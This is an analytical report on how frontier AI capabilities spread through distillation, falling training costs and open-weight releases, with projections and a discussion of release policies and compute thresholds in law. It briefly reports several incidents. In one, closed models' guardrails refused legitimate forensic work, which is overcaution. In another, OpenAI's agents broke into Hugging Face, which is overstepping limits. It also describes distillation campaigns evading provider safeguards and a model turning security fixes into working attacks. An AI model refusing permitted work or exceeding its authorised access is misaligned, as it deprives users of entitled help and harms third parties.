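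In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple trained student models using teachers of many sizes. They found that a teacher's size and training affected the student only by changing how well the teacher predicted text. A much stronger teacher could produce a worse student if the student was too small to imitate it.

The student's size therefore matters more to the imitator than the teacher's. A small student will fall short on factual recall however good the teacher's answers are, as DeepSeek's V4-Flash does compared with V4-Pro. An imitator that wants the teacher's breadth of knowledge needs a large model, along with the base training and chips it requires.

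### How much ability transfers

DeepSeek ran one of the clearest comparisons for its R1 paper in January 2025. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. They trained another copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without using R1. The scores are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
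|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B with its own reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The model distilled from R1 scored 7 to 10 points below R1 on all three tests, with a twentieth as many parameters. It also beat the copy trained with reinforcement learning, by 26 points in mathematics and 7 in science. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the cheaper way to improve a small model, but that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

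Part of the gain seems to come from bringing out abilities the student already has. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an instruction-following version of the same Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Its AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected raised it only to 53.3 percent, one more problem on a 30-problem test. A thousand examples cannot teach a model much mathematics, so most of the knowledge must have been in Qwen already. A weaker base model would probably have gained much less.

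These results probably overstate what an outsider can get from a closed service. Mathematics and programming suit distillation because software can check the answers. Both teams also had the teacher's written reasoning, which providers of closed models now try to protect. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers found a flaw in OpenAI's protection that could have made distillation cheaper. Anthropic introduced new safeguards for Claude's reasoning in October, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou.

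Imitation can look better than it is on tasks whose answers are harder to check. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the models rivalled ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style but improved little on tasks that the collected answers did not cover.

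The proliferation risk depends on which abilities spread. A teacher that refuses to help with weapons or cyberattacks supplies few direct examples of either, so a student cannot easily copy those abilities directly. But most of the campaigns Anthropic describes aimed to copy skills in programming and carrying out long tasks, which are useful for both cyberattacks and ordinary work. Anthropic argues that the student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. The student's developer would have to train it to refuse harmful requests.

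### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, Khaleej Times reports. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that when the White House accused Moonshot in July, some researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's technical innovations.

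The timing of K3 limits what Claude Fable 5 could have contributed to it. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 dates from 9 June 2026, and Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is enough time to collect answers and train on them, but almost certainly too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Any data from Fable 5 therefore probably went into the later stages of training. Moonshot may also have used earlier American models, as the agencies allege, but it still had to build the base model itself.

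Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution draws the same distinction. He told VOA that measures against distillation affect some Chinese companies sooner, because they hit the later training behind intermediate releases. Limits on computing power, he said, would have a major effect on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

Events in November gave each side some support. Z.ai missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, Z.ai had relied on answers from American models enough that losing them helped delay the release. Yet on 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai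 says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, better design accounts for part of the company's progress.

Distillation probably saved the Chinese companies months of work on reasoning, programming and agentic skills for very little money. It cannot have supplied their base models, and nobody has published the data needed to quantify its contribution. Bessent's claim, quoted by AP, that China can "never get ahead" by distilling American models holds for a company that only copies answers, but not for one that uses them as a starting point for its own reinforcement learning.

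Cutting off the companies' access to the models would be a better test if they really lost it. But Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models since OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). New US restrictions on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers also took effect on 19 November. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from losing access to other companies' model outputs rather than from a shortage of chips.

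## Projecting how fast the costs fall

Restrictions on chips and distillation may slow some followers in 2027, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability has been falling for years. If it falls by a factor of r every year, then

$$\text{cost}(t) = \frac{\text{cost now}}{r^{t}} \qquad \text{years until a budget is enough} = \frac{\ln(\text{cost now}/\text{budget})}{\ln r}$$

If the cost of training a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, one that costs $100 million to train now would cost $1 million after 4.2 years at r = 3, 2.6 years at r = 6 and 1.7 years at r = 16. Researchers disagree widely about the value of r.

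Projections need separate rates for the costs of training, running and storing a model, because developers can lower one of these costs by raising another. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the institute's findings, the amount of training text per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Because developers use the extra text to keep models small, file size can fall faster than training cost.

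### How fast training gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates training cost into how much computation a dollar buys, which depends on chips and their prices, and how much capability that computation produces, which depends on training methods and data. The yearly gains in the two multiply. If chips do 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year and better methods cut the computation needed to a sixth, the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor r of about 8 per year.

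The factor of 1.4 is the long-run annual improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar, which doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Those data end well before the current memory shortage, so it is safer to project costs both with and without this gain.

Better methods and data contribute more, but they are much harder to measure. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so researchers can't use a single test to compare models from different periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a common scale:

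$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with ability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent.

They then related ability to training compute F:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here k measures how much ability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from three generations of Meta's Llama, chosen because Meta trained the models within each generation in the same way at different sizes. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

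Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Estimates based on Llama 2 alone give a factor of 4 a year, while those based on Llama 3.1 give 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

An older, widely quoted estimate of 3 covers only the initial training on text, from 2012 to 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers behind both estimates reviews the evidence, calls it "pretty shoddy" and gives a best guess of 10 for all stages of training.

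The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, estimated how fast the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. For each level, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the model that has reached it with the least training compute so far. The median rate of decline across levels was 16× per year, and a weighted average was 60× per year.

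| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range | Years to fall 100-fold, chip prices constant | With chips improving 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older study, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9 | 3–40 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2–50 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2–200 (forecast for the next year) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
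| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | as above | 1.1 | 1.0 |

MIRI's question is the most relevant to proliferation, because a follower needs only the known method that uses the least compute to reach an existing ability. But MIRI's approach is sensitive to which models are in the data. In a table of scores and compute estimates that Epoch AI published in May 2026, DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 matches the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with an eighth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, compute needs would fall about 4,000-fold. In the same table, DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after the original GPT-4, outscores it with less than a sixth of the compute, a fall of at least 2.8-fold a year. Comparisons over longer periods are more informative because a single inefficient model distorts them less.

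The highest estimates are probably too high for other reasons. Newer models may do better on tests than in practice, and many reason at length before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to inference.

A newcomer may also gain less than the average rate implies, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Both runs were tiny by present standards, but if the pattern holds for large ones, someone with a small budget benefits less from the same published method.

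Better data probably explains much of the remaining progress. Distillation is one source of such data, but it requires access to a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training compute.

For a rough projection, r = 3, 6 and 16 are reasonable slow, middle and fast cases. An analyst who needs a probability range can use Epoch's best guess of 10, with its 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

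### How fast running costs and file sizes fall

Running costs seem to fall more slowly. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated that better methods cut the cost of running a model of a given ability about threefold a year. They looked at open models separately to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If chips also improve 1.4-fold a year, costs would fall about 4.2-fold a year. The fleet of 10,000 agents that costs $53 million a year to rent would then cost about $13 million after one year and $3 million after two.

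The file size needed for a given level of ability can fall abruptly. GPT-4, with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, had a rating of 1,275 in June 2023 on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 had a rating of 1,286 with 27 billion parameters, according to figures Epoch AI collected. At 4 bits per parameter, GPT-4's file would be 900 GB and Gemma 2's about 14 GB. This 67-fold drop is a poor guide to the yearly rate, though, because GPT-4 was unusually large for its ability.

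A model's ability can also rise without any change in size, as Mistral Large 4's did before its release. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that its August 2026 model, GLM-5.3, used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training.

### Who benefits from falling costs

Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences of cheaper training. Each year a given ability takes less money to reach, so more actors can reach it, which they call the access effect. The same budget also buys more ability each year, which they call the performance effect. Because the performance effect benefits large developers as well as small ones, the largest spenders can stay ahead.

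Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to train today, that r is 6, and that three developers keep their budgets constant.

| Developer's budget | Reaches the capability | What the budget buys after 2.6 years, at today's cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Now | $100 billion |
| $10 million | After 2.6 years | $1 billion |
| $100,000 | After 5.1 years | $10 million |

When the middle developer reaches the capability, the largest developer can train a model that would cost $100 billion with today's methods. If everyone has the same methods, the middle developer stays 2.6 years behind however long progress continues. A higher r shortens the delay but does not change the order in which developers reach the capability.

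Real leaders can do better than this because they raise their budgets. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. Leaders also keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019, but published almost none of this information for GPT-4. Followers can therefore fall further behind even as the cost of matching last year's models drops.

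If a danger appears at a fixed level of ability, the access effect determines when it spreads. Suppose that a model above some level could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The existence of better models would not make it less useful to that person. The largest developers will probably find the capability first, which gives everyone else time to prepare before a malicious actor can afford it. If the malicious actor's budget is a hundredth of the developer's, that time is 2.6 years at r = 6 and 20 months at r = 16.

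If a danger depends on which side has the stronger model, the gap in capability between the two sides' models matters more than the cost. For example, a company could use a stronger model to find and fix flaws in its software before attackers with weaker models found them. As long as the company stayed ahead, this would keep protecting it even as the attackers' models improved.

But that protection works only if the repairs reach users in time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes had been published but had not yet reached users. Faster updates would have closed that gap, but giving defenders a better model would not have.

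Pilz and colleagues point to two other limits on the protection a lead provides. In some fields, attack may be easier than defence. Even a very capable protein model, for example, might not find a treatment for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Leaders also lose their advantage when further improvement stops being useful. Software has been reading handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model would now make almost no difference.

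### How quickly open-weight models have caught up

Projections can be checked against the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI found that this lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026, up from the three months it reported in October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed one.

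The difference in scores suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so an 8-point gap is about seven months of progress. The four-month estimate is lower partly because a statistical near-tie counts as a match.

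The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests than short ones and can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

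Both results describe how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed ones. They don't predict how long the most recent advances will take to spread. Those advances include the jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which were among the largest AISI had seen. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

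The best measurement for a single home computer is from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that a top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. South Korea's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 percent on a set of hard science questions in July 2025, one point below OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. Epoch warned that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the lag in real use could be somewhat longer.

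Ahmad Osman's forecast is more cautious. He expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on one 32 GB gaming card by late 2027, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of his talk, and he calls this conservative. If he is right, a model that matches the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks would run on a gaming card nearly two years after Opus 4.6 came out.

### Comparing the formula with the record

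GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 provide a test of the formula. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, against 150.0 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error.

| Yearly factor r | Expected time for compute needs to fall 11-fold |
|---|---|
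| 3 | 27 months |
| 6 | 16 months |
| 16 | 11 months |
| 60 | 7 months |

Moonshot came close to GPT-5 sooner than even the highest rate predicts. One pair of models isn't enough to establish a rate, and Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, but the result fits a broader pattern. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, while researchers would expect a 13-month lag from the difference in computing power alone. It cites an estimate that distillation closes roughly half the gap.

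Cost formulas tend to give dates that are too late for a follower that can learn from the leader's outputs and published methods, and are better suited to a developer working alone. The observed lag between leaders and followers is the better basis for estimating when some well-funded company will match a model, while the formula is better for estimating when an actor with far less money could train one.

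### Why measures of the lag disagree

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, or very similar ones, deliberately or by accident, so public tests make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are.

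| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, broad index, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Up to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, understanding furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8–10 months |

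Even private tests may not reflect how useful a model is in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, yet their firm still prefers Fable for daily work. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, Google's closed Gemini 3 model had excellent scores but hardly mattered for agents, which is where companies were using AI tools.

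Other biases make open-weight models look worse than they are. To keep private questions secret, testers often run these models through outside companies, and faults in those companies' software can lower the scores. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested. These biases could explain part of the difference between public and private test results, but probably not most of it.

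Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind are open models* found that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight developers took to match the first leading closed model of each era, and found that this time halves with each generation. Matching o1-preview, the first reasoning model, took eight and a half months, and matching Claude Opus 4.5, which they consider the first dependable agent, took under five. But the leading developers have usually released better models by then, so open-weight developers can get faster at matching each new kind of model without getting closer to the best one.

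The gap in ability to the best model can be large even when the lag in time is short. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it matched the 3.4-month-older GPT-5.4 on a general index of ability. Both scored about 51, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

All these measures start from the date a closed model was released, but its developer may have had it for months before then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Some closed models are never released. The lag between releases is therefore the minimum time a dangerous ability will have existed before it spreads.

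### What could slow the fall

Shortages can raise hardware costs faster than better chips lower them. Apple's price per gigabyte of extra memory nearly quadrupled between 2025 and 2026, so a model would have had to shrink to about a quarter of its size to keep its memory cost the same. According to 80,000 Hours, Amazon expects to be short of computing power this year and next. Chinese chip makers also lack fast memory, and Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips this year.

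A one-time price increase causes only a limited delay, though. If chip rents doubled and stayed there, the cost of a training run would fall to a given level five months later at r = 6, or about eight months later at r = 3. A shortage would have to keep getting worse to cancel out the savings from better methods.

As models get larger, their newest abilities take longer to reach cheap machines. The largest open-weight models grew about fourfold between 2024 and 2026. An open-weight model that matches a frontier model four months after its release may still be too large for a home computer, though smaller models may reach the same ability later.

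**More inference per task** can use up the savings from cheaper tokens. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a newer model writes five times as many tokens to finish a job, the job costs half as much, not a tenth. AISI's results show how the two prices can differ:

| Comparison | 100 million tokens in a simulated attack | Average cost of a short task both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
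| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |
| **DeepSeek's saving** | **71-fold** | **45-fold** |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| **GLM's saving** | **1.8-fold** | **2.5-fold** |

DeepSeek's advantage was smaller per solved task than per token, but GLM's was larger. The comparison is approximate because the two columns come from different kinds of test and list prices include different profit margins. It also leaves out tasks that either model sometimes failed. An analyst who cares about a particular job should therefore measure the cost of completing it instead of projecting the price of a token.

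### Stating a projection as a range

A useful projection specifies the ability, the test that would show it, the actor's budget, the date of the estimate and the cost covered. A $1 million final training run, for example, is only part of the cost of rebuilding a model.

The range should come from the uncertainty in r. With Epoch's 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, the cost of a $100 million training run would fall to $1 million in 1.2 to 6.6 years, with a central estimate of two years. The range is lopsided because slow progress delays the date by much more than fast progress brings it forward. The midpoint of the range would be almost four years, about twice the central estimate.

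The next table projects dates separately for each route to the capability. It applies the figures above to a hypothetical closed model released at the end of November 2026 whose final training run cost $100 million.

| Event | Projected date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches it | March to September 2027 | Observed lags of 4 to 10 months |
| A model of similar ability runs on one gaming card | May 2027 to September 2028 | 6 months in Epoch's 2025 finding, 22 months from Osman's forecast |
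| A $1 million training run reaches it | Early 2028 to mid-2033, most likely around late 2028 | r from 2 to 50, chip prices constant |

The first two ranges are rough planning ranges with no stated probability, because the observed lags come from only a few models. They also assume that at least one capable developer keeps publishing its weights. If all such developers stopped, the first date would no longer apply, and an actor who couldn't steal the model would have to wait until training became affordable.

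An analyst could summarise the first row: "As of November 2026, we expect a downloadable model to match this one on private programming tests between March and September 2027, provided that leading developers still publish their weights." If September 2027 passes without a match, the analyst should check whether developers have stopped publishing weights or whether progress has slowed, and only then move the date.

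## Using the estimates in release decisions and rules

A developer can use estimates of what it costs to steal, run and rebuild a model when deciding whether to publish its weights. Legislators can use them to decide which models a law should cover. Governments can use them to decide how to divide their effort between stopping a capability from spreading and preparing for its spread.

### Whether to publish the weights

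Once a developer publishes the weights, outflow limits and guards no longer matter, and the main obstacle left is the cost of running the model. The developer can't reverse the decision. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Copies still circulate widely, although the original release is gone.

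Suppose two models would help equally with a harmful task that requires writing 10 million tokens. One has 30 billion parameters and the other has 2.8 trillion, like Moonshot's Kimi K3. The rental figures below use the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for 10,000 agents.

| | 30 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| File at 4.25 bits | 16 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Private machine | One gaming card, about $2,500 | Four 512 GB Mac Studios, about $89,000 |
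| Rented machine | One H200 chip, $3 an hour | Two eight-chip servers, $48 an hour |
| Rent for the task | About $50 (16 hours) | About $130 (under 3 hours) |

On rented machines, the large model costs less than three times as much as the small one, and $130 would deter almost nobody. Size matters for private use, because many people already own a gaming card that could run the small model without anyone knowing, but few own the $89,000 worth of computers suitable for the large one. Someone who rents leaves a payment record. The small model is more dangerous to publish, mainly because more people could use it unobserved.

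That difference shrinks with time. Anyone who downloads the large model can distill it into a smaller one without facing the limits that a closed service imposes. A model of similar ability could run on one gaming card 6 to 22 months after the large one appears, according to the earlier projection.

A release also adds little danger if people can already download something equally capable. DeepSeek built this comparison into a policy that it published in December 2026. According to a 3 December report by IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, the policy sorts models into three levels:

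| Level | Ability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish the weights |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against safety "red lines", strict safeguards and explicit approval. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release |
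| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis. No published weights unless DeepSeek can show, and record internally, a sufficient margin of safety |

Testing a downloadable model without guardrails makes sense, because users can remove them. But the levels depend on what other developers have released. Suppose DeepSeek withholds a model at L3 because it could help with a biological attack. Once the frontier has advanced and another developer has published a stronger model, the same model falls to L1, where the reported conditions include no test for danger. One careless release by another developer could therefore loosen DeepSeek's release conditions too. DeepSeek also judges its own models, and IT Home mentions no outside check.

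The policy is still a marked change. When DeepSeek released V3.2 a year earlier, Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that other Chinese developers have also become more cautious. Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of models deemed "world-leading".

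American companies have mostly argued against restrictions. K3's debut in July 2026 alarmed Silicon Valley, and the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

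The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. Their best argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and can't depend on a few closed providers for them. Two events in 2026 support this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, closed models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators reverse-engineer the attack, because their guardrails misclassified the work as an attack. The investigators used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. And in June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for every user. One of them, Claude Fable 5, was unavailable for almost three weeks, during which a defender with a downloaded model would have been able to keep working.

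Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied that he doesn't want a ban and considers open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejects the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, but defending against it would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

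Both sides have a commercial interest, since many signatories sell chips or computing services for running open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their examples are nevertheless compatible. Hugging Face's investigators needed a model at once and could use its answers the same day, whereas a vaccine designer with an equally good model would still have to run trials and manufacture doses. A developer therefore has a better case for publishing a model with strong hacking skills than for publishing one that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, especially if defenders have had the hacking model first.

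### Where to set a legal threshold

A law that covers only dangerous models needs some way to identify them. Most existing laws use training compute, which a developer can calculate before training starts. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, a final training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $17 million in compute, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $170 million.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
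| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must publish safety information and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| US export rule of January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP, closed weights only | Exporting the weights requires a licence | Dropped in May 2025, formally rescinded in November 2026 |

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a presumption. *Article 51* of the AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can change the number without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany want it raised to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support revising it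 and letting developers rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in July.

California counts compute from both the original training and later fine-tuning, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The state's SB 53 puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

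New York and Illinois have adopted the same 10²⁶ threshold, and Illinois also requires yearly outside audits. Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the design choices California still faces as it puts its law into practice.

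**The American export rule** would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. It exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less compute than the largest published one (Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025)). A single large but inefficient open-weight model could therefore have exempted much more capable closed models. The government knew of no model that met the criteria when it issued the rule.

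The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The formal rescission came only with a new rule released on 16 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule controls access to chips instead of weights. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Based on the H200's published speed, that amount equals about 760 H200s, well under half the number used by the fleet of 10,000 agents described earlier.

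### How well training compute predicts danger

Compute thresholds miss some capable models. The next table uses earlier estimates, including Epoch AI's for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, text training only | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Just below | No |
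| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 have nearly the same score on Epoch's index of general ability, but only GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would cross that threshold if later training added just over 3 percent to its total training compute. Kimi K3, which started Washington's debate over open weights, has 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Reaching the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, so Kimi K3 may be below it.

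Efficiency gains make this worse each year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. To keep covering that ability, legislators would have to lower a 10²⁶ threshold to about 3 × 10²⁴ within two years, less than was used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. To keep covering only the most advanced models, they would have to raise it instead, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

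The same conflict appears in a dispute over a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, says that Anthropic wrote the bill and that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is right that more companies will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. A revenue test like California's can exempt start-ups from the heaviest duties, but the exemption would also cover a small company with a dangerous model.

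Distillation lets a developer make a model more capable with very little additional compute. Training a student with 49 billion active parameters three times on the 28.8 billion tokens from the earlier example takes about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.25 percent of the EU's threshold. Generating those tokens with a teacher that has 100 billion active parameters takes even less, about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A law could count both and still leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which is the source of most of the benefit. The 2025 export rule would have exempted such a student if it started from published weights, because the rule allowed at least 10²⁵ operations of further training.

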